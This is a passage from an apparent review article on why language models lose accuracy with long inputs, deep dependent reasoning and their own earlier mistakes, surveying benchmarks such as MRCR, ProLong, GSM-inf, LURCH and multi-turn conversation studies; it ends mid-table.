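Token position can explain the losses with masked filler, which dilution cannot explain because the masked tokens never entered the softmax. Llama and Mistral both encode a token's position by rotating the vectors that attention compares, by an angle that grows with the position. The attention score for a pair of tokens then depends partly on how far apart they are. If a distance was rare in training, the model had little opportunity to learn how to score tokens that far apart.

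Pairs of distant tokens are rare even in long documents. A text of L tokens contains L − d pairs that lie d tokens apart, so only a quarter of all pairs are more than half the text's length apart, and only 1% are more than nine tenths apart. Shorter documents contain no pairs at these distances. Chenxin An and colleagues tested whether this rarity matters in *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* (2024). They changed the position numbers while a model was running so that distant tokens appeared to lie at closer distances, which were more common in its training. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 72B gained more than ten points on two long-context benchmarks without further training. Because An and colleagues changed only the positions, this is stronger evidence that rare distances contribute to failure than a correlation between length and failure would be. It mostly concerns finding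 information, but Du and colleagues argue that the same training bias also harms what the model does with that information. Their masked inputs don't measure that harm cleanly, because no training text contains an empty gap of 30,000 positions.

A shortage of suitable training examples could also leave a model with little practice at using distant text. The last few paragraphs of a long document are usually enough to predict the next word, so the model rarely needs a fact from a hundred pages earlier, even when one is present. The evidence is indirect. GPT-4o and Gemini held up much better than Llama and Mistral, possibly because their developers trained them on more tasks that depend on distant text, but the models differ in many other respects.

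The last proposed cause is text that resembles the answer. In the softmax example, a token with a score of 7 takes as much weight as 1,097 filler tokens, because exp(7) is about 1,097. One statement that resembles the answer can therefore lower accuracy as much as several pages of clearly irrelevant text. Models did worse when Chroma's researchers added a single statement similar to the correct one but with the wrong answer, and four such statements lowered scores further. In *More Documents, Same Length*, Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025) varied the number of documents while keeping the total length fixed. Most models did worse with more documents, so a test that adds documents to lengthen the input changes both the length and a second factor that can affect accuracy, the number of documents.

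These causes can act together, and how much each contributes probably differs between models and tasks. A reasoning model may also write out fewer steps when its context is long, which would be another way that added text leads to wrong answers.

### Retrieval near a million tokens

Developers now test retrieval at far greater lengths than 30,000 tokens. A common test is MRCR, which OpenAI released in its current form. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Long Context* (2025) describes how it works. The model receives a long conversation made up of requests for short pieces of writing and the replies to them. Several of the requests are identical, such as requests for a poem about tapirs. At the end, the model must reproduce a particular reply, such as the second tapir poem, and put a given string of random characters in front of it. An answer without the string scores zero. Otherwise a program scores how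 closely the answer matches the original text, so an average of 98% does not necessarily mean that 98% of the answers were perfect.

The hardest common version has eight "needles", which are identical requests that the model has to tell apart by their order. This is much harder than finding one odd sentence in a pile of essays, because the seven wrong needles are the kind of distractor that lowers accuracy most.

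Scores on the eight-needle version near a million tokens have risen quickly. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, it reported a score of 76%, compared with 18.5% for its earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* give the following percentage scores for inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and of 512,000 to a million.

| Model | 256K to 512K tokens | 512K to 1M tokens | Developer |
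|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 66.3 | 55.5 | Meta |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5 | 73.8 | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0 | 96.3 | OpenAI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (max) | 98.5 | 98.1 | Meta |

The scores of 76% and 98%, reported about seven months apart, aren't directly comparable. Anthropic reported a "1M variant", while OpenAI and Meta grouped inputs into bands by length, with the upper band starting at about half a million tokens. Meta doesn't state how many needles it used, but its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol match OpenAI's for eight. OpenAI gives each model's best score across reasoning effort levels. Meta's 98.1% is for the "max" setting, which wasn't yet available when Muse Spark 1.3 launched on 2 September, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). Each developer was also reporting on its own model.

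Comparisons within one developer's table are more reliable, and they show large differences. The upper-band score rose by 42.6 points from one version of Muse Spark to the next. The decline from the lower band to the upper band also shrank, from 17.7 points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.7 for Astra and 0.4 for Muse Spark 1.3.

However, retrieval does not improve with every new model. Citing Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which reports the model's test results, the technology website All Things How says the eight-needle score at a million tokens fell from 78.3% for Opus 4.6 to 32.2% for Opus 4.7. (The launch announcement gave 76% for Opus 4.6.) At 256,000 tokens, the score fell from 91.9% to 59.2%. Between the same two models, the share of software problems solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports, rose from 80.8% to 87.6%. These results don't conflict, because the software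 problems seldom need close to a million tokens. But they show that a new release can be much worse at telling eight similar requests apart and still be better at demanding work.

The high scores show that the best models can now find and copy the right passage from an input of several hundred thousand tokens, even among similar passages. If such a model gets a long task wrong, failure to find the information is a less likely explanation than it was for GPT-3.5-Turbo in 2023. It is still possible, because the MRCR question specifies exactly what to fetch, while in ordinary work the model must first realise that it needs something. *Long-context Language Models Fail in Basic Retrieval Tasks Without Sufficient Reasoning Steps* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) also reports that models with nearly perfect scores on standard retrieval tests failed some other basic cases, and that prompts which led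 them through enough reasoning steps largely solved the problem. High scores at the greatest reasoning effort may therefore overstate how well a model retrieves information when it answers quickly.

The scores are much weaker evidence of how well a model reasons about what it finds. Llama's results show this most clearly, since its accuracy on the multiple-choice questions fell by 24 points while its recitation stayed at 97%. The training that raised MRCR scores to 98% may also have removed such losses, for instance by giving models more practice with distant positions. This is plausible because GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 had already lost little accuracy at 30,000 tokens. But neither OpenAI nor Meta reports how well its model solves the same problem alone and inside a million tokens. MRCR can't measure this, because its items require no further problem-solving once the model has found the right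 poem.

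## How the number of dependent steps limits accuracy

A problem with almost no text can also be long if solving it takes many dependent steps. In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models fail completely once such a problem passes a certain size. Critics replied that the test was partly at fault.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

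Shojaee and colleagues tested models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on four puzzles whose size they could set. One was the Towers of Hanoi. In another, River Crossing, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat under a rule about who may stay with whom. The other two involve swapping coloured checkers along a row and rearranging stacks of blocks. The models had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list.

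Accuracy fell to zero on all four puzzles as the puzzles grew larger. Reasoning models solved larger puzzles than ordinary models before their accuracy also reached zero. Their chains of thought lengthened as the puzzles got harder, but shortened near the point where accuracy collapsed, even though the models had tokens left. Including the correct procedure for the Towers of Hanoi in the prompt made little difference.

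Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). A tower of fifteen discs takes 32,767 moves to solve. At roughly ten tokens per move, listing them would take over 300,000 tokens, but the models could write only about 64,000. Lawsen also pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, so the test had marked models wrong for failing to solve impossible problems. When he asked instead for a short program that prints the moves for fifteen discs, models could write one.

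Both objections are right but explain only some of the failures. Claude was already failing at ten discs, where the 1,023-move solution fits easily within the limit. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, found that models still had trouble at around eight discs when they could give their moves in stages. On River Crossing, by contrast, models solved puzzles with more than a hundred pairs once the researchers used only solvable ones.

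The collapse also looks more sudden than it is when accuracy is plotted against the number of discs, because each extra disc doubles the number of moves. A model that gets 99% of moves right throughout would solve 73% of five-disc puzzles (31 moves), 28% of seven-disc puzzles (127 moves) and under 1% of nine-disc puzzles (511 moves).

The results still support a narrower finding. The reasoning models of early 2025 could state the procedure for the Towers of Hanoi but could not reliably carry out a few hundred dependent moves, and they wrote less when the puzzle became too large for them. This is weak evidence that reasoning stops at a certain puzzle size, especially since Meyerson and colleagues later had language models complete a million moves of the same puzzle by voting on each move.

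### Proofs that branch

The Towers of Hanoi is a famous puzzle, so its solution appears many times in models' training data. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* avoids this problem by generating new logic problems at random, and it tests much more recent models. In one example, translated into English, an employee may use a computer system if they have approval and training. Approval requires, among other things, that the employee has been verified. Verification requires a background check, which requires proof of identity. Determining whether Alice may use the system therefore requires applying four rules in sequence.

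The generator works backwards from the question, first creating a rule that would prove the queried statement, usually with about two conditions. At least one condition gets a proof exactly one level shallower than the statement's, and the others get proofs of random depth up to that depth. The generator repeats this for every condition until it reaches plain facts, then shuffles all the rules and facts. It also makes a second version of the question, whose answer is no, by changing one fact so that the proof fails. Only one rule can prove each statement, so a solver never has to backtrack.

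The ProLong benchmark has 200 questions at each even depth from 0 to 22. Half have the answer "provable", so guessing scores 50%. All eight models were nearly perfect on shallow proofs, and most were close to chance beyond depth 10. Claude Opus 4.7 was about as accurate as GPT-5.5 through depth 12, but its accuracy dropped sharply between depths 14 and 16 and was near chance at depth 22. GPT-5.5 stayed accurate until about depth 16 and scored 67% at depth 20.

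If a model solves a share k of the questions and guesses on the rest, getting half of those right, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2. The 67% score therefore corresponds to solving about 34% of the questions.

Most errors were wrong answers of "unprovable", which models gave more often as proofs got deeper. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrongly rejected 97 of the 100 provable queries. It correctly rejected 91 of the unprovable ones, but only 11% of its reasoning traces for these named the missing fact. GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84, and its reasoning summaries named the missing fact in 34 of them. Since OpenAI releases only summaries, GPT-5.5 may have found the missing fact more often, but many of the correct answers probably came from defaulting to "unprovable".

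At the greatest depths, the models did not write enough to have checked the proofs in full. A typical depth-22 program has about 2,400 rules and 6,400 facts, and the proof needs all of them. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote fewer than 20,000 tokens on average at every depth, which at depth 22 is little more than two tokens for each rule or fact. Copying out the program would have taken about 62,000 tokens, close to these models' limit of 64,000. Part of Lawsen's objection therefore applies here too, because the scores at depth 22 reflect how much the models wrote, and were allowed to write, as well as how well they reason.

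### Separating depth from text

The typical program grows from 133 tokens at depth 0 to 62,000 at depth 22, so only the extra questions, which ask about the same program at different depths, can separate the effect of depth from that of text length. These questions go up to depth 10. The table gives the average accuracy of four open models: DeepSeek-V4-Pro and three versions of Qwen.

| Proof depth | Typical length of a program built for that depth | Accuracy | Accuracy when the program has about 2,600 tokens at every depth |
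|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 133 tokens | 99.1% | 85.5% |
| 2 | 197 tokens | 99.1% | 83.3% |
| 4 | 351 tokens | 97.8% | 77.3% |
| 6 | 690 tokens | 89.5% | 76.5% |
| 8 | 1,329 tokens | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| 10 | 2,543 tokens | 69.8% | 68.3% |

At depth 0, the model only has to check whether a fact is on the list. Lengthening the program from 133 tokens to 2,600 lowered accuracy on this task by 13.6 points. With the program held at 2,600 tokens, going from depth 0 to depth 10 lowered accuracy by a further 17.2 points. Over this range, program length and depth affected accuracy about equally.

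The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of depth. The rules that a shallow question doesn't need look exactly like the ones it does, so they probably lower accuracy more than the same amount of ordinary prose would. A deeper question also uses more of the program's rules, so the total amount of work still rises with depth even though the length of the text stays the same.

### Chains of 128 steps

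*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) reports results that seem to contradict the Prolog benchmark. It tested sixteen open models, all small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card, on chains of the form "If A then B. If B then C." Given the first statement, the models had to say whether the last was True, False or Indeterminate. At 128 steps, fourteen models scored 95% or more on valid attempts (one of the fourteen had only three valid attempts), and all seven models without a trained chain of thought scored 100%.

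The seven models' perfect scores are poor evidence that they can follow 128 dependent steps. The right answer was True on every chain, so a model that always answered True would have scored 100%. The seven models were also limited to 128 output tokens, which is too few to write out 128 steps, so they must have answered without working through the chain in writing.

A solver can also take a legitimate shortcut. It can combine "if A then B" and "if B then C" into "if A then C", and it can do this for all the neighbouring pairs in a chain at once. Each round halves the number of links, so 128 links need only seven rounds. Reasoning depth is defined by the best available method, so this problem is seven steps deep. The results don't show whether any model used this shortcut internally.

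In a second phase, Islam and colleagues kept the chain at four steps and added up to 128 irrelevant rules. Most models remained accurate with 32 irrelevant rules. Three models dropped to 80% accuracy with 128, and DeepSeek-R1 14B dropped to 65% with only 64. The correct answer was again always True.

In the third phase, the rules implied that a statement halfway along a five-step chain was true, but another line negated it. Islam and colleagues counted only Indeterminate as correct. The seven models without a trained chain of thought scored between 0% and 0.3%, and the reasoning models scored between 7.5% and 72.5%. However, the prompt did not include an instruction to answer Indeterminate when statements conflict. In classical logic, contradictory premises imply every statement, so True is a defensible answer. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may reflect how models interpreted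 the labels.

The results of the three phases fit a simple habit of answering True. Four of the seven models without a trained chain of thought scored at least 95% throughout the first two phases and almost zero in the third. This habit doesn't explain the results of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which got every valid 128-step chain right and also recognised 72.5% of the contradictions. But the model could have looked for a contradiction and answered True if it found none. To rule this out, the test would need long chains with one link missing, similar to ProLong's proofs with one fact altered.

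Apart from this weakness, there is good reason to expect chains to be easier than ProLong's proofs. On a chain, each rule leads to only one next rule, and the solver has to remember only where it is. When a rule has two conditions, the solver must prove the first, which may involve hundreds of further rules, and then come back to the second. The Prolog paper describes its problems as simple chains, but its statistics show trees whose size roughly doubles with every two levels of depth.

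| | Depth | Rules in the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 22 | 22 |
| Chain | 128 | 128 |
| ProLong proof | 10 | about 95 |
| ProLong proof | 12 | about 200 |
| ProLong proof | 22 | about 2,400 |

A chain of 128 steps has about as many rules as a ProLong proof of depth 10 or 11, roughly the depth at which most models in that benchmark approached chance. The two tests' results therefore seem to conflict much less when compared by number of rules instead of number of levels.

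### Work that grows faster than the text

The amount of work can also grow with the length of the input, at a rate that depends on the question. *Recursive Language Models* (2025), by Alex Zhang, Tim Kraska and Omar Khattab, compares three kinds of task. Finding one planted sentence takes the same work however long the text is, apart from the search itself. Counting how many entries in a list belong to each category requires judging every entry, so the work grows in proportion to the length of the list. Finding all pairs of users whose entries meet a joint condition requires judging every pair, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of users.

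Suppose a model makes each judgement with 99.9% accuracy, and the answer counts only if every judgement is right.

| Entries in the list | One judgement | One per entry | One per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 99.9% | 97.5% | 74% |
| 50 | 99.9% | 95% | 29% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 90% | 0.7% |
| 200 | 99.9% | 82% | under 0.1% |

The model is equally accurate throughout, and the text in each row is the same length for all three tasks. Yet testing only the first task would suggest that the model handles long inputs perfectly, while testing only the third would suggest that it fails at 100 entries. GPT-5's results had this general pattern. As the input grew, its score for finding a sentence held up, its score for counting declined, and its score for pairs fell earliest. The table exaggerates the differences, because the real tasks gave some credit for partly correct answers and a clever solver could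 label each user once and then combine the labels. It still shows why no single "effective context length" applies to a model across all tasks.

These judgements don't depend on one another, so the tasks can be very demanding without requiring many dependent steps. If a model that generates one token at a time writes the judgements down, it still has to do so in sequence, and it may run out of space.

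*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH* (Jain and Velingker, 2026) measured how extra work affects accuracy when the length of the text stays fixed. The main task gives a model about 26,000 random words, or 128,000 tokens, and asks for the one place where five consecutive words are in alphabetical order. With high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 4.6 found it 97% of the time and GPT-5.4 62%. Their scores were 23% and 12% when the question asked for the longest alphabetical run instead, which required comparing every candidate with the best so far.

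Next, Jain and Velingker scattered eight decoys through the list, each with two neighbouring words swapped. Claude's score fell from 97% to 1%, and GPT-5.4's from 62% to 0%. When all the decoys sat close to the correct answer, the scores rose to 98% and 70%. Both arrangements had the same decoys and the same amount of text, so the difference came from having to search the whole list for candidates.

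A final comparison used shorter words, so 60,000 words fit into the same 128,000 tokens. GPT-5.4's accuracy dropped from 92% to 10%, even when it was allowed to write up to 128,000 tokens. Token count alone can't explain the drop, because it stayed the same.

Most of the tests allowed 16,000 tokens of output, and running out was the main cause of failure. Raising the limit to 128,000 took GPT-5.4 from 62% to 92% on the basic task. But in the few cases where Jain and Velingker gave Claude a higher limit, it sometimes used 50,000 to 60,000 tokens and then declined to answer.

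### Changing the steps and the text independently

School arithmetic problems separate the number of steps from the length of the text more cleanly, because a computer can generate a problem with any number of operations and then add irrelevant quantities. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *GSM-∞* with stories about animals in zoos, teachers in schools and awards at film festivals. They first built a network of quantities in which each depends on others, such as a total that depends on the numbers of lions and monkeys. To lengthen the text without changing the answer, they added quantities that depend on the original ones but don't affect them. These additions look just like the rest of the problem.

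Without added text, accuracy usually stayed near 100% at first as the number of operations rose, then fell steeply and levelled off near zero. On the hardest problems, GPT-4o dropped below 50% at 18 operations, OpenAI's o3-mini at 70 and DeepSeek-R1 at 100.

The initial plateau means that o3-mini must have made more errors per operation as the problems grew. If it had a constant chance of error per operation and reached 50% accuracy at 70 operations, it would have averaged about 86% on problems with up to 30, but it averaged 94%. A mixture of easy and hard problems can't explain this, because a mixture makes accuracy fall faster at the start. The operations may have become harder to keep track of, but problems with more operations also have longer texts, so depth isn't the only possible cause.

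Adding text lowered some models' accuracy much more than others'. Zhou and colleagues summarise each model's performance by the area under its accuracy curve, which is larger if the model stays accurate over more operations.

| Model | No added text | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3,606 | 935 | 477 | 314 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2,842 | 1,182 | 896 | 813 |
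| Llama 3.1 70B | 1,542 | 479 | 395 | 356 |

DeepSeek-V3 was clearly the best of these three models without added text and the worst at 32,000 tokens. Carrying out many operations and ignoring similar-looking text are therefore at least partly separate abilities, and a model's score on one isn't a reliable measure of the other. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems, but a similar reversal could occur in any generation.

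Researchers control the number of steps in these tests, but the texts are artificial. *Beyond Context Length* instead uses real documents, such as financial reports, novels and scientific papers. Its benchmark, LURCH, has 6,550 questions about documents of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. The model Gemini 3.7 Flash mapped the steps from the evidence to each answer. A question's depth is the number of steps in the longest chain where each step depends on the one before. For example, deciding which of two films came out first has a depth of two, because a reader must look up both dates before comparing them.

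In this collection, depth and length are almost uncorrelated (r = −0.01), so a statistical model can estimate their effects separately. The paper reports that scores drop about as much when depth doubles as when length doubles. By that estimate, going from two dependent steps to four would lower the score about as much as going from a 60,000-token document to a 120,000-token one.

Both drops are small. Within a given source of questions, accuracy is 1.6 points lower at the upper quartile of depth than at the lower quartile, and 1.7 points lower for the same comparison on length. The depth figure is probably too low, because many sources have the same depth at both quartiles and count as no change. In the nine sources where the depth quartiles differ, the loss is 3.0 points for depth and 2.1 for length. Errors in the depth labels could also hide part of the effect. When a second model, GPT-5.6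 Terra, mapped the same questions, it agreed with Gemini on the exact depth only 66% of the time.

The small effects in LURCH don't conflict with the collapse in ProLong, because LURCH's questions are mostly shallow, and a third of them have a depth of one. The questions come from existing tests rather than an experiment that varied only depth, so other differences between shallow and deep questions may contribute to the drop. The study also couldn't establish whether length harms deep questions more than shallow ones. It has firmer evidence that length does more harm when the relevant passages are widely scattered.

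### Training on deeper problems

If models fail on deep problems because they have had little practice, training should help. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* with ScaleLogic, a generator of logic problems much like ProLong's. Each problem offers four statements, only one of which follows from the given facts. Each of the other three could be proved if not for one missing or altered premise, so the model has to look for the flaw and can't just pick the statement that looks most plausible.

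They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. For each depth D, they counted the training steps T needed to reach 90% accuracy on new problems. The results fitted a power law,

T = a × D^γ

where a is a constant and γ sets how quickly the cost rises with depth. With only "if-then" rules, which form plain chains, γ was 1.05, so doubling the depth roughly doubled the training. Allowing a rule to have several conditions turned the chains into trees and raised γ to 1.67, at which doubling the depth takes about three times as much training. With "not", "or" and "for all" added, γ reached 2.60, and doubling the depth took about six times as much. The gap between chains and branching proofs thus appears in the cost of learning as well as in test scores.

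The order of the problems also mattered. On proofs with several conditions per rule, γ was 1.33 when training moved gradually from shallow to deep problems, and 2.36 when it used only the deepest ones. A model that starts with very deep problems rarely solves one, so it may have little to learn from.

Some of the benefit carried over to other subjects. Training on the richest logic raised the average score on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning from 49.4% to 60.1%. With training on plain chains, the average levelled off at around 52%.

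Wang and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of long reasoning is not built into the architecture of language models. Their results support this over the depths they trained on, where the number of training steps needed, T, rose steadily and never reached a limit. But deeper problems may also need longer answers, which T doesn't count, so the total computation may rise faster than γ implies. With the richest logic, models trained on proofs up to depth 12 or 14 could solve some deeper ones, but their accuracy fell to chance at about three times the depth they had trained on.

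## How a model's earlier mistakes lead to new ones

During a long run, the model writes a growing share of its own context. Unlike a document or a user's message, its earlier answers are often the starting point for its next step, so it can carry a wrong result forward. They are also examples of how the assistant in this conversation behaves. Since a model writes by predicting what comes next, it may well follow a page of bad arithmetic with more bad arithmetic.

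The second effect is that a model makes more mistakes when its context contains its own earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. To measure it, they needed a task in which carrying a wrong result forward doesn't count as a new mistake.

### A running sum

The prompt contains a dictionary of a hundred common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn, the user names one word. The model looks up its number, adds it to a running total that starts at zero, and replies with only the new total. Because the model is given both the plan (which word to look up) and the knowledge it needs (the word's number), any mistakes it makes are in execution.

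In one of their dictionaries, "alarm" is 88, "coach" is −31 and "doubt" is −64. The table shows the same three turns twice, first without errors and then with an error of ten at the second turn.

| Turn | Word | Correct total | Total in a run with a slip | Is the turn correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alarm | 88 | 88 | yes |
| 2 | coach | 88 − 31 = 57 | 67 | no |
| 3 | doubt | 57 − 64 = −7 | 67 − 64 = 3 | yes |

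The task as a whole failed at the second turn. The third total is also wrong, but that turn counts as correct because the model took a correct step from 67. If accuracy on single turns declines during a run, something other than carried-over errors must therefore be the cause.

Sinha and colleagues tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families with reasoning switched off. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error, which implies an average accuracy of about 95.5% or lower per turn. The measured accuracy per turn also fell as the runs went on.

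Models stayed nearly perfect over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers, so neither operation was the problem by itself. Accuracy declined slowly when the user supplied the numbers and the model only kept a running total, and much faster when the model also had to look up each number. A few of the errors were only in formatting. Qwen3-8B in particular sometimes wrote out the whole sum instead of just the total, which was counted as wrong.

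### Rewriting the record

By turn 100, the context is longer than at turn 1 and usually contains more mistakes. Either could lower accuracy. To separate the two effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, chose what share of them would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

If every earlier answer in the record is right, the model has no mistakes to imitate, so any drop in accuracy between turn 1 and turn 100 comes from the longer context. Raising the share of wrong answers doesn't change the number of turns and barely changes the amount of text, so any further drop comes from the mistakes.

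Both length and self-conditioning reduced accuracy. With a fully correct record, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, and larger models lost less. Three very large models without trained reasoning, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were nearly perfect at turn 100, but their accuracy fell steadily as the share of injected errors rose. Greater size had largely removed the effect of length, at least over a hundred short turns, but not self-conditioning.

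Self-conditioning may be a side effect of a useful ability. Models can learn a new task from a few worked examples in the prompt, and larger models are better at this. The same ability could lead a model to learn from earlier errors in a conversation that the assistant gets its sums wrong, and so to make more errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it directly.

The scoring counts a turn as wrong even if the model has noticed an earlier mistake and corrected it, for example by returning to the true total of −7 when the record says 67. Some of the measured loss could therefore come from corrections, but probably not much. To restore the true total at turn 100, a model would usually have to add up many numbers again, and without written working, none of the large models in the study could reliably add more than six at once.

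Telling models to check their previous total before each answer gave mixed results. It helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the checks filled up their context and accuracy then collapsed sooner. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context worked much better. This remedy suits the task because the model needs only the last total from earlier turns. But it removes text as well as errors, so its success doesn't show whether the errors or the amount of text had lowered accuracy.

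### Why reasoning may prevent the effect

When Sinha and colleagues turned on the Qwen3 models' trained reasoning, self-conditioning disappeared. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

They offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing the task, which may weaken its tendency to write whatever usually comes next. The other possible cause is that the software deletes a reasoning model's chain of thought after each turn, so the model has less of its past in view on the next turn. The models' written reasoning did not refer to their answers from earlier turns, which fits the second explanation, although a model must still get the current total from somewhere.

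Gemma3 models, which had no such trained reasoning, kept self-conditioning even when asked to think step by step. Their working had to stay in the context from turn to turn, because they stopped writing it once the earlier examples were removed. They therefore differed from the Qwen3 models both in training and in what stayed in the context, and the comparison can't show which difference mattered. To make a fair record for the Gemma3 models, the researchers also had to generate artificial working, because if they changed only the final answers, the original working contradicted them.

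The evidence that reasoning stops self-conditioning comes from one family of open models, Qwen3, released in 2025. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tests the same Qwen3 sizes, and nobody seems to have published results of the injected-error test for 2026 frontier models.

A model that reliably solves a problem on its own may fail it after giving wrong answers earlier. *Pigeonholing* (2026) describes a test in which models attempted each spatial-reasoning problem 50 times, with and without two wrong answers from earlier turns in the context. If the wrong answers did equal harm on every problem, the problems a model found easy would still be the easiest, and the correlation between the two sets of scores would be close to 1. It was 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.13 for GPT-4.1, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. For the small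 model Gemma2 9B, on a different set of problems, the correlation fell from 0.30 with two wrong answers to about zero with ten. The correlations don't measure how much accuracy fell on average.

### How many steps fit in one turn

If a model gets all the words at once, it doesn't see any earlier answers of its own. Sinha and colleagues searched for the longest list that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. The last column of the table gives the error rate per step that, if constant, would produce 80% success.

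| Model (2025) | Steps in one turn | Implied errors per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | about 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | about 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | about 1 in 540 |

All four models reasoned before answering. The figures are from 2025 and are based on 20 to 50 attempts per model. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the figures don't show the limits of current models.

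They also don't measure reasoning depth, because adding in pairs would turn 2,176 numbers into one total in only twelve rounds, each depending on the one before. A model could in theory learn this shortcut, so Sinha and colleagues repeated the test with a chain of 2 × 2 tables of numbers to multiply, which theorists believe is harder to do in parallel. No model managed even two tables without written working, but they managed substantially more with it. The shortcut isn't available in the main experiment, because the user reveals each word only after the model has answered the previous one.

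How the work is divided into turns also matters. For the same total number of additions, Qwen3-32B did worse when they were split into many short turns, while Gemma3 12B did best with very short or very long turns and badly in between. A model's score on one long turn is therefore a poor guide to its performance on the same work spread over a conversation.

### Repeated mistakes in agents' records

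To see whether self-conditioning affects realistic work, Sinha and colleagues read through failed agent runs that other researchers had annotated, looking for notes that described an agent repeating its mistakes until the run failed. They estimate that this happened in about 20% of the failures on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and other tools. The share was 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, where agents do household chores in a text-based simulation. In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results.

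These percentages are much weaker evidence than the running sum. An agent that misunderstands how a shop's search works will probably search badly every time, whether or not it can see its earlier attempts. To show that seeing those attempts made later searches worse, someone would have to correct the mistakes in the agent's record and let it continue, as in the injected-error experiment. That is difficult here because, as Sinha and colleagues point out, people may disagree about whether a given action was a mistake.

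### Early guesses in conversation

An early mistake can also be a wrong guess about what the user wants. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) studied this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by taking complete instructions from existing tests and revealing them a piece at a time.

One problem asks how long Jay will need to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. When the problem is divided across several messages, the first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages mention his sister, the 20 an hour, the target of 60 and finally the melting. Before that last message, a model might reasonably answer three hours. Once it learns about the melting, it should start again. If it adjusts its old answer, it might reason that 24 snowballs melt in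 three hours and take another 1.2 hours to replace, and arrive at 4.2 hours instead of five.

A second language model played the user and chose which piece to reveal next, at most one per turn. The conversation ended when the model under test gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out, and its best attempt counted. This scoring favours the divided version, because the model gets several attempts at each question instead of one. Laban and colleagues ran more than 200,000 conversations with fifteen models on six kinds of task, including programming, database queries, school mathematics and summaries.

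Every model did worse in the divided version, losing 39% of its original score on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 97 to 68 on programming and from 98 to 36 on writing commands for other software. When all the pieces came in a single message, models kept about 95% of their original scores, so the rewording had done little harm.

Laban and colleagues attribute most of the fall to unreliability. They define aptitude as the score a model reaches in about the best tenth of its runs on an instruction, and unreliability as the gap between that score and the score in about the worst tenth. Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability more than doubled. But each model had ten runs per instruction and most tasks were pass or fail, so a model that passed only two runs would still get full marks for aptitude. A stricter measure might show a larger loss of aptitude.

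Early guesses seem to lower a model's score. On programming and mathematics problems, models averaged 31 points in conversations where they first attempted an answer in the first fifth, and 64 where they waited until the last fifth. This is only a correlation, since the problems that invite early answers may also be harder. Still, an early attempt gives a model more chances to be right, which should have raised its score.

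In early 2026, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported new results from Laban's team. The loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the 39% is relative to the original instruction, while The Decoder describes the newer loss as relative to the same pieces in a single message. Measured that way, the 2025 loss would have been about 36%.

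### What a fresh start recovers

Laban and colleagues advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to ask the model to collect all their requirements, and then take that summary to a new conversation. They didn't test this procedure. Their advice rests on how well models did with all the pieces of a task in one message, which is what a perfect summary would provide. A model that has already made wrong assumptions could include them in its summary. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) warns of a similar problem when a model audits a conversation, because the model tends to stick to the assistant's earlier reasoning if it can see it. The paper proposes rebuilding the task description from the user's messages alone.

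The experiments did test two ways of repeating the information without starting afresh. The scores are averages over four of the tasks.

| How the model receives the instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
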